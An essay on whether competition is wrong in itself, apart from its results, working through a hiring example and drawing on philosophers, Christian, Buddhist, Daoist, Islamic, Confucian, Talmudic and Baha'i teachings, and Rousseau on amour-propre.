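# Is competition wrong in itself?

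## What competition is and what it would mean for it to be wrong in itself

Competition determines who gets many of the things people want, such as jobs, university places, research grants, customers and public office. Critics usually object to its results, saying it wastes effort, widens inequality, tempts people to cheat or pushes them into dangerous risks. A separate question is whether competing can be wrong even when its results are no worse than those of the alternatives. Both religious and secular thinkers have argued that it can, though others disagree.

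Suppose a hospital has one vacancy for an accountant, and Ruth and Karim, both honest and well qualified, apply. The panel interviews them properly and offers the post to Ruth, and Karim finds other work a few months later. Suppose too that drawing a name from a hat would have gone no better, because the hospital would have hired an equally good accountant and the loser would have been equally unhappy. Many people will see nothing to object to here. Someone who thinks that competition is wrong in itself has to find the fault in a case like this, where the usual complaints don't apply.

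### The structure of competition

Competition is a situation in which one party's success in getting a good prevents or reduces another's. It arises when the parties cannot all have the good in full and what they do (how well they interview, how fast they run, what prices they charge) decides who gets it, or how much each gets. Competition need not have a single winner. Two bakeries on one street can both make a living, although a customer who buys a loaf at one doesn't need a loaf from the other.

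Alfie Kohn, whose *No Contest* (1986) is a book-length attack on competition, defined it more strictly as "mutually exclusive goal attainment", in which my success requires your failure. Fredericks (2018) adopts this definition in *When Wanting the Best Is Bad*. It fits the hospital well and the bakeries badly, unless each baker's goal is to drive the other out. Drissen and Engelen (2024), in *Putting yourself on the line*, define competition narrowly in another way, because they are writing about competition for jobs, grants and university places. For them, a competition has rules for comparing performances and ranking the participants, and those who rank highest receive scarce goods at the expense of the rest. They add that the ranking itself creates another scarce good, the status of winner. Karim lost the job, as he could have in a lottery, but the panel's decision also made him second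 best.

Scarcity alone does not amount to competition, and Hussain (2020), in *Pitting People Against Each Other*, calls it a serious mistake to treat rivalry as something that nature imposes. He imagines two patients who need a transplant when there is only one kidney. Their community could hold a lottery or have them play tennis for it. The patients' interests conflict just as much either way, but only in the tennis match can they do anything to win the kidney or deny it to each other. Hussain concludes that social institutions turn scarcity into rivalry. That may go a little far, since two hungry people who spot the same berry bush can race for it without any institution. But it holds for the hospital, where someone chose to hold interviews and could have drawn names instead.

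A good isn't scarce merely because only one person can use it. Martin (2022), in *The desirability of institutionalized rivalry*, gives the example of a cafeteria with enough sandwiches for every customer. Only one person can eat each sandwich, but no customer prevents another from having one.

Competition is a situation a person is in, while competitiveness is a person's desire to surpass others, and either can occur without the other. Drissen and Engelen mention the contestant who enters a televised baking contest purely for love of baking. The judges still rank the cakes and send the worst baker home, so she is in a competition whether or not she cares about winning. Siblings, on the other hand, can badly want to outdo each other when nothing is at stake. According to a reader's summary, *Notes on “No contest”* (2019), Kohn drew much the same distinction between "structural" competition,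 a win-or-lose framework outside the person, and "intentional" competition, which lies in the person's own aims.

Ill will is even less essential to competition. Hussain observes that a tennis player only has to intend to return every ball. If she does, she wins, and her opponent's defeat can be a side effect that she foresees but does not intend. A duel is different, because its rules may name as winner the one who intentionally kills the other. It is harder than the tennis example makes it seem to say how far a real competitor can want to win without wanting the other to lose, but hatred is not a necessary part of the structure of competition.

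Finally, rules distinguish a competition from a brawl, a point Drissen and Engelen take from the business ethicist Christoph Lütge. The boundary is blurred because rivals often compete where there are few rules or nobody enforces them. But people can object to a brawl for its violence, and whether competition itself is wrong becomes a puzzle only when people follow rules that seem decent.

### Parallel and friction competition

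Ruth and Karim never met. Each wrote an application at home and answered the panel's questions alone, and neither could affect the other's answers. In a trial, by contrast, much of each barrister's work is refuting the other. The political theorist Shai Agmon (2022), in *Two Concepts of Competition*, called the first design parallel competition and the second friction competition.

In parallel competition, the rules give each competitor a separate path and keep the others off it. The model is a 100-metre sprint, in which each runner covers the distance as fast as possible and the officials compare the results only afterwards. In friction competition, the rules make the competitors clash, and no result exists independently of the clash. Agmon's main institutional example is the adversarial trial, where each side attacks the other's case and the attacks are supposed to leave the court with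 better arguments and fewer biases. Any public benefit is supposed to come from the sum of many separate efforts in parallel competition, and from the clash itself in friction competition.

The longer treatment in Agmon (2023), *Liberal Democracy, Competition, and the Institutional Limits of Markets*, clarifies the distinction between parallel and friction competition. The distinction doesn't depend on what the competitors intend, or on whether they compete for a fixed prize or enlarge the total. A sprint, for example, has a fixed prize, since only one runner can win the gold medal, but it is still parallel. Parallel competitors do compete, because a faster rival lowers a runner's placing even without affecting her time. Agmon accepts that both kinds of competition set people against each other but finds the parallel kind less confrontational. He suggests that friction competition may give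 organisers an additional duty of care to control the harm that competitors do to one another.

Actual institutions seldom involve only one form of competition. Agmon and Bagg, in an article drawn from their 2026 chapter *In Praise of Friction*, point out that a firm can raise its profits by making a better product, but also by predatory pricing or lobbying for favourable regulation. They think no regulator can limit every firm to the first method.

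The distinction matters to the moral question because critics of competition often speak of interference, which has a wide and a narrow sense. In Hussain's wide sense, one person's plan interferes with another's if carrying it out would block the other's success, so Ruth interferes with Karim just by getting the job. In Agmon's narrower sense she doesn't interfere with him, because nothing she did affected how well he could perform. An objection to hampering or attacking other people would therefore apply to the barristers but not to the applicants. To criticize the applicants' competition as well, a critic has to object to merely gaining a good that another person must then go without.

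### The act, the desire and the institution

People who call competition wrong may be objecting to what Ruth does when she competes, to what she wants, or to the hospital's decision to fill the post by a contest. They may also be objecting to a labour market in which people have to win contests like this one to earn a living.

Someone can want a job without wanting to surpass anyone. Fredericks defines an exclusionary desire as a desire for something under a description that makes it logically impossible for anyone else to have it too. A student may want to ace a test to confirm that she understands the material, or to outperform her classmates. Only the second desire is exclusionary, even if she studies the same way and gets the same mark in either case. Similarly, Ruth may want interesting work and a salary, which in principle everyone could have, or she may want to be the one the panel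 preferred to Karim. Fredericks stresses that sport could survive without exclusionary desires, since athletes can play for fun or to beat their own best performance.

A verdict on one of these does not settle the others. Suppose it is wrong to make people's livelihoods depend on beating others. Then the fault lies with whoever set up or maintains the arrangement, and Ruth, who has rent to pay and no other route to a salary, may have done nothing wrong by applying. Or suppose Karim applied only because he could not bear to see Ruth, an old classmate, do better than he did. His motive may deserve criticism, but he could have sent the same application without it, and it makes the hospital's procedure neither better nor worse. One can also criticize the act alone. If Ruth already had a comfortable post and knew that Karim was about to lose his home, a friend might urge her to withdraw without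 thinking her vain or believing that hospitals should give up interviews.

Much of the philosophical writing addresses only one of the three. Hussain notes that the well-developed literature on how people should act inside adversarial institutions, which includes Arthur Applbaum's *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), does not directly address whether the institutions themselves are sound. His own target is institutions whose rules make one member's pursuit of a goal interfere with another's, which he calls rivalry-defining arrangements. He judges the rules apart from the players' state of mind, so Monopoly remains a game of rivalry even if everyone playing is too drunk to form a coherent wish to win.

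The three may still influence one another. Fredericks believes that competitive arrangements and exclusionary desires reinforce each other, and if she is right, someone who condemns the desire has some reason to re-examine the hospital. But that step needs evidence about how contests affect people, which makes the argument one about results.

### "In itself"

To call competition wrong in itself is to object to it for a reason that does not depend on worse results. Objections to cheating and unfairness are different, because they don't apply to an honest and fair contest. If Ruth had forged a certificate, the wrong would have been the deceit. If the panel had favoured a director's niece, the wrong would have been the favouritism, and Drissen and Engelen would add that the procedure had become less competitive to that extent, since the panel had stopped comparing performances.

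Harm is harder to set aside, because writers who seem to condemn competition as such often turn out to be arguing from harm. Drissen and Engelen ask what is morally problematic about competitions "even if they are fair", which sounds like the question about Ruth and Karim. They answer that competitions for important goods predictably harm the people in them through psychological and emotional harm, opportunity costs (what people give up in order to compete) and estrangement from one another. Kohn takes a harder line, likening competition to eating lead rather than licorice, meaning that the problem is not only one of quantity. Yet the reasons he gives are also harms. Something can be harmful by nature, in any amount, and still be wrong only because of that harm. If contests were painless and required people to give up little, most of this case against them would no longer apply.

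Estrangement is the doubtful item on the list, because the word can name either a bad result or an objection that would hold even without one. Drissen and Engelen count it as a harm that competitors suffer. They take the idea from Hussain, who asks whether an institution's rules are consistent with citizens' caring about each other, and he does not judge this by how people under the rules feel.

An objection to competition "in itself" also need not apply to all competition. Hussain objects to competition in institutions that control access to important goods and that members are not expected to be free to leave, but not to a casual game of tennis. His objection can still be to competition in itself if the rivalry itself makes the institution defective, whatever its effects.

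An objection of this kind may take different forms, which make different demands. Someone may hold that rivalry between people is an intrinsically bad state of affairs, bad apart from anything that follows from it. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, in its entry *Deontological Ethics*, describes valuable states of affairs as those that all agents have reason to achieve, and a bad state would correspondingly be one that everyone has reason to prevent or reduce. ("Results" has to exclude the rivalry itself here. Otherwise a world with more rivalry would automatically have worse results, and the objection could never arise between equal outcomes.)

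A pro tanto objection is a real moral reason against something, which stronger reasons can outweigh. Drissen and Engelen claim only that the harms they describe are objections of this kind, and they decline to judge whether any particular competition is justified overall.

A constraint is a moral limit on what a person may do, even to prevent more acts of the same kind by others. In Rawling's example in *Deontology*, a consequentialist who thinks intentional killings of the innocent are bad, and wants as few of them as possible, may have to commit one to prevent many. A constraint forbids this. Some philosophers treat constraints as absolute, but McNaughton and Rawling (2011) report in *Deontological ethics* that others let a person break one when that is the only way to avoid catastrophe.

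A constraint against competing would forbid Ruth to apply for the job at all, at least when no catastrophe threatened. Hussain criticizes competition but does not want a constraint that strong. He writes that "no plausible account of political morality would rule out competition altogether". A weaker objection, which the hospital's need for a competent accountant could outweigh, is easier to defend.

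## Religious objections to rivalry

Religious teachers have long warned against rivalry, but few of them wanted to forbid competition altogether. Most of their warnings are about the wish to stand higher than someone else. Others are about what people compete for, or how they treat each other while they compete. Since the nineteenth century, some religious writers have also attacked the idea that competition should govern a whole society.

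### The wish to be greater than someone else

In Philippians 2:3 the apostle Paul tells Christians to do nothing out of *eritheia* or empty conceit, and to humbly count others above themselves. Translators render *eritheia* as "selfish ambition" or "rivalry". The word is rare in earlier Greek, though Aristotle used it for scheming to win public office. Paul uses it again in Galatians 5:20, in a list of "works of the flesh" that also includes enmity, jealousy and fits of anger. Six verses later he asks his readers not to become conceited, provoking and envying one another. The Greek verb translated as "provoking" can also mean challenging someone to a contest.

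Paul is criticizing an attitude in these passages. He supports his call for humility with the example of Christ, who in Paul's account was equal with God yet took the form of a servant. If the one person entitled to the highest rank gave it up, the people below him have little justification for fighting over theirs.

Paul probably doesn't mean the command to count others above oneself as a rule that people must always give way to others. If he did, Ruth and Karim would each withdraw in the other's favour, and the hospital would have no accountant. Humility doesn't require false beliefs about who is better at bookkeeping, and in many translations of the next verse Paul tells readers to look to other people's interests as well as their own, so they may still pursue some interests of their own. In 1 Corinthians 9:24 he reminds readers that only one runner in a race gets the prize and urges them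 to run like the winner, although every believer can win the prize he has in mind.

In Philippians 1:15–18, Paul writes from prison that some people are preaching Christ out of envy and rivalry, hoping to make his imprisonment harder. He attributes their preaching to *eritheia*, often translated "selfish ambition", yet he is glad that people are hearing about Christ. The passage bears closely on whether competing can be wrong when the results are no worse, because Paul welcomes the result without excusing the motive. But these preachers also wanted to hurt him, so the passage can't show that he would have condemned a friendlier wish to make more converts than he did.

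In Mark 9:33–37, Jesus asks his disciples what they were arguing about on the road. They stay silent because they had been arguing about which of them was the greatest, though ill will plays no part in the story. He tells them that anyone who wants to be first must be last of all and servant of all, and he puts a child in front of them. A child had little standing in that society, and welcoming one did not raise a man's rank.

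It makes more sense to read Jesus as telling the disciples to stop caring about their ranking than as telling them to compete for first place by outdoing each other in service. Someone who serves in order to outrank the other servants is still competing over rank, as the disciples were when they argued on the road. Jesus doesn't warn that the quarrel will divide the group, although it does cause anger in the next chapter, when James and John ask for the best seats in his glory and the other ten find out.

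The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas worked out more exactly which of these feelings are wrong. In his *Summa Theologiae* (online as New Advent's *Question 36. Envy*), he adopts an older definition of envy as "sorrow for another's good" and distinguishes it from similar kinds of sorrow. Suppose Karim is sad that Ruth got the job. He may be afraid that she will use it to harm him, and this fear may be innocent. He may be sad because he has no such job himself. Aquinas calls this zeal, and thinks it praiseworthy when the good is a virtue, while zeal for a worldly good such as a salary may be sinful or sinless. Karim may believe that Ruth doesn't deserve the job, a feeling that Aristotle called *nemesis*, or indignation, and thought respectable. Or he may be sad because her success surpasses his and makes him look smaller. Aquinas considers this envy in the proper sense, and always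 a sin, because Karim is grieving over something that should make him glad.

Aquinas classes envy as a mortal sin in its kind because it is grief over a neighbour's good, whereas charity, the love that Christians owe their neighbours, involves rejoicing in that good. However, he thinks that envy's first stirrings are minor faults, which occur even in very good people. Following Gregory the Great, he also lists what envy leads to, including hatred, malicious gossip and joy at a neighbour's misfortune, but he thinks the sin is complete before any of these appear.

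Competition gives people many occasions for envy. Aquinas observes that a commoner doesn't envy a king, because people envy those who are near them and whom they are trying to rival or surpass. He doesn't conclude that they should avoid contests. He answers the objection that Jerome, in a letter about a girl's education, recommended giving her companions to envy, so that she would be "nettled when they are praised". Aquinas replies that Jerome meant zeal, the effort to keep up with people who are better than we are. A classroom contest would then be acceptable if the pupils end up wanting what the best pupil has, without wishing that she lacked it.

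The desire that Fredericks calls exclusionary is a harder case. If Karim wanted only the work and the salary, his disappointment is zeal, but if he wanted to be the one the panel preferred, he is disappointed at being second to Ruth. That disappointment looks so much like envy that one could argue the desire behind it is suspect. Aquinas doesn't argue this in his question on envy, and there is a good reason not to, since Karim could want first place, lose it and still be pleased for Ruth, as many athletes are for the people who beat them.

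*Envy and Self-worth*, a modern critique of Aquinas, argues that his definitions do not properly distinguish envy and miss some clear cases of it. It proposes adding that the envious person sees himself as inferior and measures his own worth by comparison with others. If that is right, Karim's trouble begins before the panel announces its decision, with the habit of judging his worth by who is ahead of him. Centuries after Aquinas, Jean-Jacques Rousseau built a secular criticism of society on that habit.

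The best-known Buddhist verse on winning is Dhammapada 201, in which the Buddha says that victory breeds hatred, that the defeated live in pain, and that the peaceful live happily because they have given up both victory and defeat. The Samyutta Nikaya, an early collection of his discourses, has a close parallel, which he speaks after one king has beaten another in battle. The verse objects to victory because of its results. This is a strong argument against war, but a weaker one against a chess game between friends, which may not distress the loser at all.

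The Buddhist teaching on conceit (*mana*) holds that comparing oneself with others involves an error about oneself, besides making people unhappy. Conceit takes three forms, the thoughts "I am better", "I am equal" and "I am worse". The third is surprising, especially beside Paul's advice to count others as above oneself. But a runner who comes last and decides that she is worthless makes the same mistake as a winner who thinks himself superior. In a discourse to a young man named Sona, the Buddha says that people who rank themselves in these ways, based on bodies and feelings that don't last, fail to see things as they really are. Accepting this objection in full requires accepting the Buddhist doctrine that there is no permanent self to rank.

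This teaching doesn't prohibit competing, since in the Buddhist account only a fully awakened person is free of conceit. Conceit even has a temporary use. In the Anguttara Nikaya, the Buddha's attendant Ananda tells a nun that one can rely on conceit to abandon it. For example, a monk hears that another monk has reached liberation and thinks, "Why not I?" This comparison, which Aquinas would have called zeal, motivates him to work and takes nothing from the other monk.

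Not contending is also a recurring ideal in the *Daodejing*, the Chinese classic traditionally attributed to Laozi. In chapter 8 the highest good resembles water, which benefits everything without contending and settles in low places that people despise. Someone who lives like water has no use for the high ground, so she doesn't struggle with others for it. But in chapters 22 and 66 nobody in the world can contend with the sage because he doesn't contend, and in chapter 73 the way of heaven wins without contending. A reader could take these lines as advice on how to become unbeatable, in which case the sage still wants to win and has only changed his tactics. A more charitable reading is that they describe what happens to people who have stopped trying to win, and that it won't happen to anyone who stops in order to become unbeatable.

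Chapter 3 moves from the individual to society, advising rulers that people will not contend if rulers do not exalt the worthy, just as people will not steal if rulers do not prize rare goods. This applies directly to the hospital panel, which exalted Ruth by ranking her above Karim. However, the argument is about the results of exalting people, and it has an obvious drawback, because a ruler who never singles out able people may have trouble finding them.

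### Contests that religious texts approve

Several scriptures recommend the right kind of rivalry. In the Qur'an at 5:48, God tells the religious communities that he could have made them a single community but gave each its own law and way to test them. He tells them to compete in good works, which they can do without agreeing on who has the truth, and says that he will settle their disagreements when they return to him. Sura 102, on the other hand, opens by rebuking people who are distracted until they go to their graves by *takathur*, rivalry for worldly increase. Commentators usually take this to mean increase in wealth, children or the size of one's clan.

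Two adjacent verses of the Qur'an, 57:20 and 57:21, show most clearly why it matters what people compete for. They contrast boasting and rivalry in wealth and children with racing towards God's forgiveness and a garden as wide as heaven and earth. Someone who accumulates wealth in order to have more than others can succeed only while those others have less. The garden, however, has room for everyone. If competition requires that one party's success prevent or reduce another's, the race towards it hardly counts as competition. Those in the race give each other a standard to match, and a community that gives generously to the poor makes it no harder for its neighbour to do the same.

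Competing to do good works can still be wrong. Two rich men might each try to build the larger hospital so that the city will talk about him. Qur'an 2:264 warns against spending one's wealth for people to see. Both men can help the sick, but each is trying to be the city's greatest benefactor, which only one of them can be. The motive for a good work has to match its object, so a contest in generosity can be wrong even though the patients are better off for it.

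For Confucius, how people conduct the contest matters most. In Analects 3.7 he says that the gentleman (*junzi*, a person of cultivated character) doesn't contend, unless perhaps in archery. The archers bow and give way to each other as they go up to shoot, and afterwards they come down and drink. By custom the losers drank. Confucius concludes that even in contending such a person remains a gentleman. Each archer presumably wants to hit the target, but the ceremony requires them to show respect for each other before and after the result, so winning doesn't entitle anyone to act superior to the loser.

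Mencius, the most influential of Confucius's early followers, used archery to describe the right response to losing. In *Mencius* 2A:7, the archer who misses doesn't resent the person who beat him, but looks for the fault in himself. Archery is a good example because it is what Agmon calls parallel competition, and no archer can spoil another's shot. Wrestling would fit less well, since a wrestler who loses has at least some reason to think about what his opponent did.

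Neither the bowing nor the self-examination requires any belief about gods, and most secular readers will find the ideal attractive. It is less clear how widely the ideal applies. The losing archer drinks a cup of wine and goes home, but Karim is left without a salary however well Ruth behaves. One may admire how gentlemen compete in a ceremony without thinking that courtesy would be enough to justify a contest for someone's living.

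The rabbis of the Talmud, a compilation of Jewish law and debate, considered contests of this sort. In *Bava Batra 21*, as published in English by the Talmud study site Hadran, Rav Huna rules that if a man runs a mill in an alleyway and a neighbour sets up another beside it, the first miller may stop the second, because he can say, "You are disrupting my livelihood". The other rabbis object, citing an older teaching that a man may open a shop next to another man's shop, or a bathhouse next to another's bathhouse, and tell the established owner that each of them is operating in his own space.

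Neither side considers the newcomer's motive. He may bear the miller no ill will and simply need the money. They disagree about his act, and in particular whether a person who has built up a trade has a claim on his neighbours not to take it from him. Rav Huna could still allow small acts of rivalry. Rabbi Yehuda had forbidden shopkeepers to attract children with toasted grain and nuts, but the other Sages had allowed it because a rival could answer walnuts with almonds. In discussing the mill, the rabbis note that someone could agree with the Sages about the walnuts and still side with Rav Huna, since a second mill takes away customers who previously had nowhere else to go.

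Rav Huna, son of Rav Yehoshua, a different rabbi with a similar name, held that a resident of an alleyway can't stop another resident of the alleyway from taking up the same trade. A townsman can keep out a competitor from another town, unless the competitor pays taxes in the townsman's town. Under this rule, people gain the right to compete by sharing a community's burdens. The rule doesn't depend only on harm, because the miller loses the same customers whether the new mill belongs to a taxpayer or a stranger.

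Rav Yosef says that even Rav Huna would let one schoolteacher set up beside another, because Ezra had required towns to have teachers alongside each other. Someone objects that the teachers might grow lazy. The answer, in Hadran's *Bava Batra 22*, is that "jealousy among teachers increases wisdom". Rava and Rav Dimi of Neharde'a disagree about whether a town should replace its teacher with a better one. Rava would keep the first teacher, for fear that the replacement would become negligent without a rival. Rav Dimi cites the same saying and expects the replacement to work harder still. An older translation, *Baba Bathra 21*, has "the jealousy of scribes" and reports the same disagreement.

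After Aquinas, the saying is surprising, because the rabbis don't claim that the teachers' feelings are pure. They permit the contest because jealousy between teachers helps children learn more Torah. This justification rests on the result, and it depends on what the teachers are competing over, since the pupils gain whichever teacher comes out ahead. The rabbis make other exceptions on similar grounds. Travelling perfume sellers may enter any town so that women there can buy cosmetics. When the residents of one city barred some wool merchants, the merchants could still sell enough to live on while they collected their debts.

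Scholars could even receive a monopoly, on the ground that trading kept them from their studies. When Rav Dimi, who had praised the jealousy of teachers, arrived by ship with a cargo of dried figs, the head of the Babylonian Jewish community asked Rava to find out whether he was a scholar and, if so, to reserve the market for him. Rava's student tested Rav Dimi with a question about an elephant that had swallowed a basket. Rav Dimi couldn't answer, so he didn't get the market. His figs rotted, and he went to complain.

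### Competition as the law of a society

The Christian Socialists complained that a society could be badly arranged even if people competed for good things with good manners. They were a small group in London led by the Anglican theologian Frederick Denison Maurice, the priest and novelist Charles Kingsley, and the barrister John Malcolm Ludlow. They began working together in 1848, when revolution had broken out in Paris and the Chartists were demanding political rights for British workers. Newspaper reports on the misery of London's poor, including the tailors and needlewomen, then pushed them towards practical action. In January 1850 Maurice wrote to Kingsley: "Competition is put forth as the law of the universe. That is a lie."

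Maurice's charge that competition rests on a lie is different from the charge that it does harm. He believed that God is the Father of all people, so they already belong to one family, whether or not they behave like it. On this view, a theory that society is at bottom a struggle between self-interested individuals misdescribes what people are to each other, and a society that arranges its work by that theory treats brothers as opponents. *The Origins and Aims of F. D. Maurice's Christian Socialism* (Pahman, 2023) quotes Maurice's first tract, in which he writes that the Bible tells of "a Divine family" and has no "great strife of individual competitors" in it. In the same tract he calls anyone a socialist who thinks co-operation a "stronger and truer principle" than competition.

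Maurice also objected to the results of competition. He credited Christianity with saving society from the dissolution that competition always threatened to cause. He helped found a tailors' association whose workers were to receive the profits, and he probably wouldn't have done so if the tailors had been thriving. But the claim about the family doesn't depend on their poverty, because even if every London tailor had been comfortable, he would still have denied that rivalry was the law of their lives.

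Historians disagree about how much of the market Maurice rejected. Spartacus Educational's *Frederick Denison Maurice* quotes his biographer Bernard Reardon, who writes that he disliked competition as "fundamentally unchristian". Pahman, who works at the Acton Institute, an American organisation that defends free markets on religious grounds, thinks that Maurice did not object to economic science. He cites Maurice's praise for Adam Smith, whose laws of exchange Maurice saw as a check on greed, and a letter suggesting that workers would let capitalists run their businesses as they liked if capitalists looked after them better. The two accounts can be reconciled, because someone can accept that prices obey laws, trade under them, and still deny that competition explains what holds a society together. Pahman himself grants that Maurice rejected competition and rivalry on grounds of Christian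 brotherhood.

The three founders didn't share one programme. Emmett (2023), in *Nineteenth-Century British Christian Socialism*, describes Maurice and Kingsley as educators above all, who wanted the Church to be a model of co-operation, whereas Ludlow traced the trouble to an economic system based on competition and put his energy into worker-owned workshops. Yet Ludlow was more willing than Maurice to accept competition in practice. He saw that the workshops needed to compete with each other to keep costs down, find better methods and keep prices affordable for working people.

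That concession raises a difficulty for the whole movement. Tailors who join a co-operative stop competing with each other for work, but their co-operative competes with every other tailoring business in London. Maurice could reply that he objected to making competition the basis of society, and that a tailor who spends his day among partners lives by a different principle even if his shop has rivals. But that reply does not fully remove the difficulty, because the men in the rival shops also belong to the divine family.

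Other Anglicans had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same belief that God orders the world. The economist Thomas Malthus had argued that population constantly presses on the food supply. Emmett cites the historian Anthony Waterman on how clergymen such as J. B. Sumner and Richard Whately interpreted this argument. They accepted that scarcity was unavoidable and thought God had designed it to train people for the life to come. They also thought that competition turned human weakness to good use and that the success of markets was evidence of divine wisdom. A Christian therefore can't settle the question merely by appealing to God's order, but has to say whether that order is more visible in the family or in the market. It is hard to see what argument could persuade someone who started on the other side.

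The Catholic Church took a position between Maurice and his opponents. Pius XI issued *Quadragesimo Anno* (Vatican, 1931), an encyclical, or formal letter of papal teaching, during the Great Depression and forty years after Leo XIII's letter on the condition of workers. John XXIII's *Mater et Magistra* (Vatican, 1961) describes business in Leo's time as running mainly on unrestricted competition. In paragraph 88, Pius calls free competition "justified and certainly useful provided it is kept within certain limits", but says that it "clearly cannot direct economic life". He says that what he calls social justice and social charity must direct it, with public authority protecting the order they create.

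On this view Ruth and Karim may compete for the job, and the hospital may ask them to. But Pius rejects leaving the whole economy to contests like theirs and trusting that a good order will emerge. Much of his case is about what happened when people tried this. In paragraphs 107 and 109 he argues that unlimited competition lets only the strongest survive, often those who fight hardest and listen least to their consciences. He also argues that it ends by destroying itself, as the winners gather enough power to replace the free market with an "economic dictatorship". Although he says that competition produces this concentration by its own nature, his objection, like Kohn's, is still to a harm, which good competition law might prevent.

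Pius also makes an argument that depends less on results. Following Aquinas, he defines order as a unity that arises when many things are well arranged, and he infers that members of a society need a bond that unites them, which a struggle between competitors does not supply. Even a football match needs rules, a referee and a shared interest in having a match, and the teams' wish to beat each other provides none of these. In paragraph 83 he complains that the labour market divides people into two opposing lines, and he wants associations in which employers and workers in the same industry belong together according to what they contribute.

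Economists who trust the market reply that prices co-ordinate the plans of strangers who share no purpose, creating a real order that nobody directs. Pius rejects this mainly by pointing to the record, so the dispute depends on evidence about how economies work. His alternative has dangers too. He describes a recently founded system of state-approved syndicates, which readers generally identify as Mussolini's, that bans strikes and lock-outs. He praises the peace it brings between classes, then reports the fear that the state is taking over what citizens should do freely. Removing a contest between workers and employers may mean that someone stronger than both decides for them.

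The Baha'i Faith, which Baha'u'llah founded in nineteenth-century Persia, centres its teaching on the unity of humankind. Baha'u'llah's son and successor, Abdu'l-Baha, listed commercial competition and industrial rivalry among the world's continual strifes, along with religious strife, racial bias and political contention. In *Is Competition Unholy?*, a personal column with no official authority, Langness quotes the passage in reply to a reader who plays hockey and kendo and wonders whether he should. Langness tells him that competition can challenge people to do their best as long as it doesn't lead to anger or hatred.

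In his list, Abdu'l-Baha criticizes communities that fight each other instead of uniting, but he gives no argument there that two honest shops on one street are in the same condition as two hostile sects. Langness adds his own reasons, which are harms such as injuries in violent sports, economic battles that hurt people, and wars between nations. A Baha'i could instead argue, as Maurice did, from the claim that people are already united under God, and that argument wouldn't depend on these harms.

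### What depends on results and what depends on theology

The argument that people should avoid rivalry because it deprives them of salvation is about results, since spiritual harm is a kind of harm. Paul warns the Galatians that people who do the works of the flesh won't inherit the kingdom of God, a greater loss than any employer could inflict. The argument differs from a secular complaint about stress or anxiety in the size of the loss and in the evidence for it. Anyone who believes in that loss will also deny that two arrangements have equal outcomes when one leads more people into sin.

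The wrong can also explain the damage. Aquinas holds that envy damages the soul because it is contrary to charity, and that it is contrary to charity because the envious person grieves over another's good. So he objects to envy in itself, though he also believes it is ruinous. Dhammapada 201, read alone, objects to victory only because of the hatred and pain it causes, so it wouldn't apply to a victory that caused neither. The Buddhist teaching on conceit is harder to classify. It identifies a belief that would be false even if it made people happy, but the Buddha corrects such beliefs to end suffering.

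Much of what Aquinas says about envy doesn't depend on belief in God. Many people with no religion think it is mean-spirited to be sorry about a friend's success merely because it makes one look worse, even if the friend never finds out. But his objection to indignation rests on a religious premise. Aristotle approved of being pained when undeserving people prosper, while Aquinas forbids it because he thinks God justly allows them their riches, either to correct them or to condemn them. Without that premise, Karim has every right to be indignant if the panel hires a fraud.

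The duty behind the argument is also weaker outside its religious setting. Under Christian charity, Karim should rejoice in the good of every neighbour, including a stranger who wants the same job. Most secular moralities require only that he treat Ruth honestly and perhaps help her in an emergency, and they let him be indifferent to her career. He can then try as hard as he likes to win without failing in any duty to her, provided that he doesn't begrudge her success. A secular reader who wants to condemn the wish to win, as well as the resentment that may follow losing, will need a further argument.

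Maurice's objection loses more without God. He argued that competition denies a fellowship that already exists among all people because God is everyone's Father. A secular version needs some other relationship that requires competitors to care about each other's success. Hussain looks for one among citizens who share institutions, but that covers fewer people. It leaves out, for example, a London tailor and a Paris tailor, who were brothers in Maurice's view but are not fellow citizens.

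## Secular objections to wanting to outdo others

Ergen and Kohl (2020), in *Rival views of economic competition*, cite international surveys since the 1980s in which a clear majority call competition good rather than harmful. Drawing on more than a thousand works in economics and the social sciences, they also sort the moral arguments about economic competition into six groups. Four are mainly about its effects on economic welfare, social order, distribution and freedom. The other two concern human character and how competitors treat each other, and do not depend on results alone. Secular critics of the wish to win have usually started from one of these two concerns, though several end up arguing from results.

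### The need to be esteemed above others

In his *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755), Rousseau distinguishes two ways people care about themselves. *Amour de soi*, or love of oneself, is every animal's interest in its own preservation. *Amour-propre* is a relative feeling that inclines each person to think himself more important than everyone else. If Karim is hungry, a sandwich will satisfy him whatever Ruth is eating. If he wants people to think him a better accountant than Ruth, he can't know whether he has succeeded without comparing himself with her.

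Rousseau thinks that people acquired amour-propre by living together, though he admits that his account of how it happened is conjecture. The earliest humans lived alone, and each was the only spectator of his own life. They sometimes fought over food, but the loser saw no contempt in the blow and took no more offence than if he had lost his prey in a storm. Later, families built huts near each other, and neighbours gathered around a large tree to sing and dance. They began to look at each other and to want to be looked at. Everyone thought most highly of the best singer, the strongest man or the most eloquent speaker, and Rousseau calls this the first step towards inequality and vice. The favourites became vain and scornful, while the others felt shame and envy. Soon everyone claimed respect as a right, and people often found contempt harder to bear than the injury that came with it.

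In Rousseau's account, the rivalry at the dance begins before anyone competes for a living, since no one's food depends on how well they sing. Property comes later. Once people work iron and farm the land, they depend on each other, and small differences in talent grow into large differences in wealth. They then want to be richer than their neighbours, "less from a real need than to set oneself above others". Rousseau says the universal desire for reputation eventually turns all men into "competitors, rivals, or rather enemies".

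Rousseau explains in *Emile* (1762), a treatise on education told through the story of a boy and his tutor, why nothing can satisfy amour-propre. Love of oneself is content once a person's true needs are met. But someone moved by amour-propre prefers himself to others and also demands that they prefer him to themselves, which they will not do because they feel the same way about themselves. This explains why even the winner is discontented. The best singer in the village may have all the applause and still be unsatisfied if she wants her neighbours to agree that she matters more than they do.

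Rousseau uses love to introduce the losers' problem, which is simpler. A young man who wants a woman to prefer him has to be more lovable, at least in her eyes, than every other man. Once he learns how sweet it is to be preferred, he wants everyone to prefer him. Other people want the same thing, so many of them must be disappointed.

One might reply that a society can have many rankings. The village's best singer, strongest man and most eloquent speaker could be three different people. Similarly, the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people's self-esteem would be safer in a society that had no single agreed measure of a person's worth. Rousseau, however, thought that people measure each other by wealth, rank, power and personal merit, but finally reduce the other measures to wealth, because money is the easiest to pass around and can buy the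 rest. That may be true of some societies, but it seems exaggerated as a general rule, since a chess champion or a respected midwife need not feel inferior to bankers.

Even if only one person can be first, wanting to be first isn't necessarily wrong. Ten applicants can't all have the same hospital job, and nobody thinks them corrupt for wanting it. The desire to be first is different, and is what Fredericks calls an exclusionary desire, because the hospital could create nine more jobs but nobody could create nine more first places. Yet someone might have even an exclusionary desire without caring much about satisfying it, and do no harm by it.

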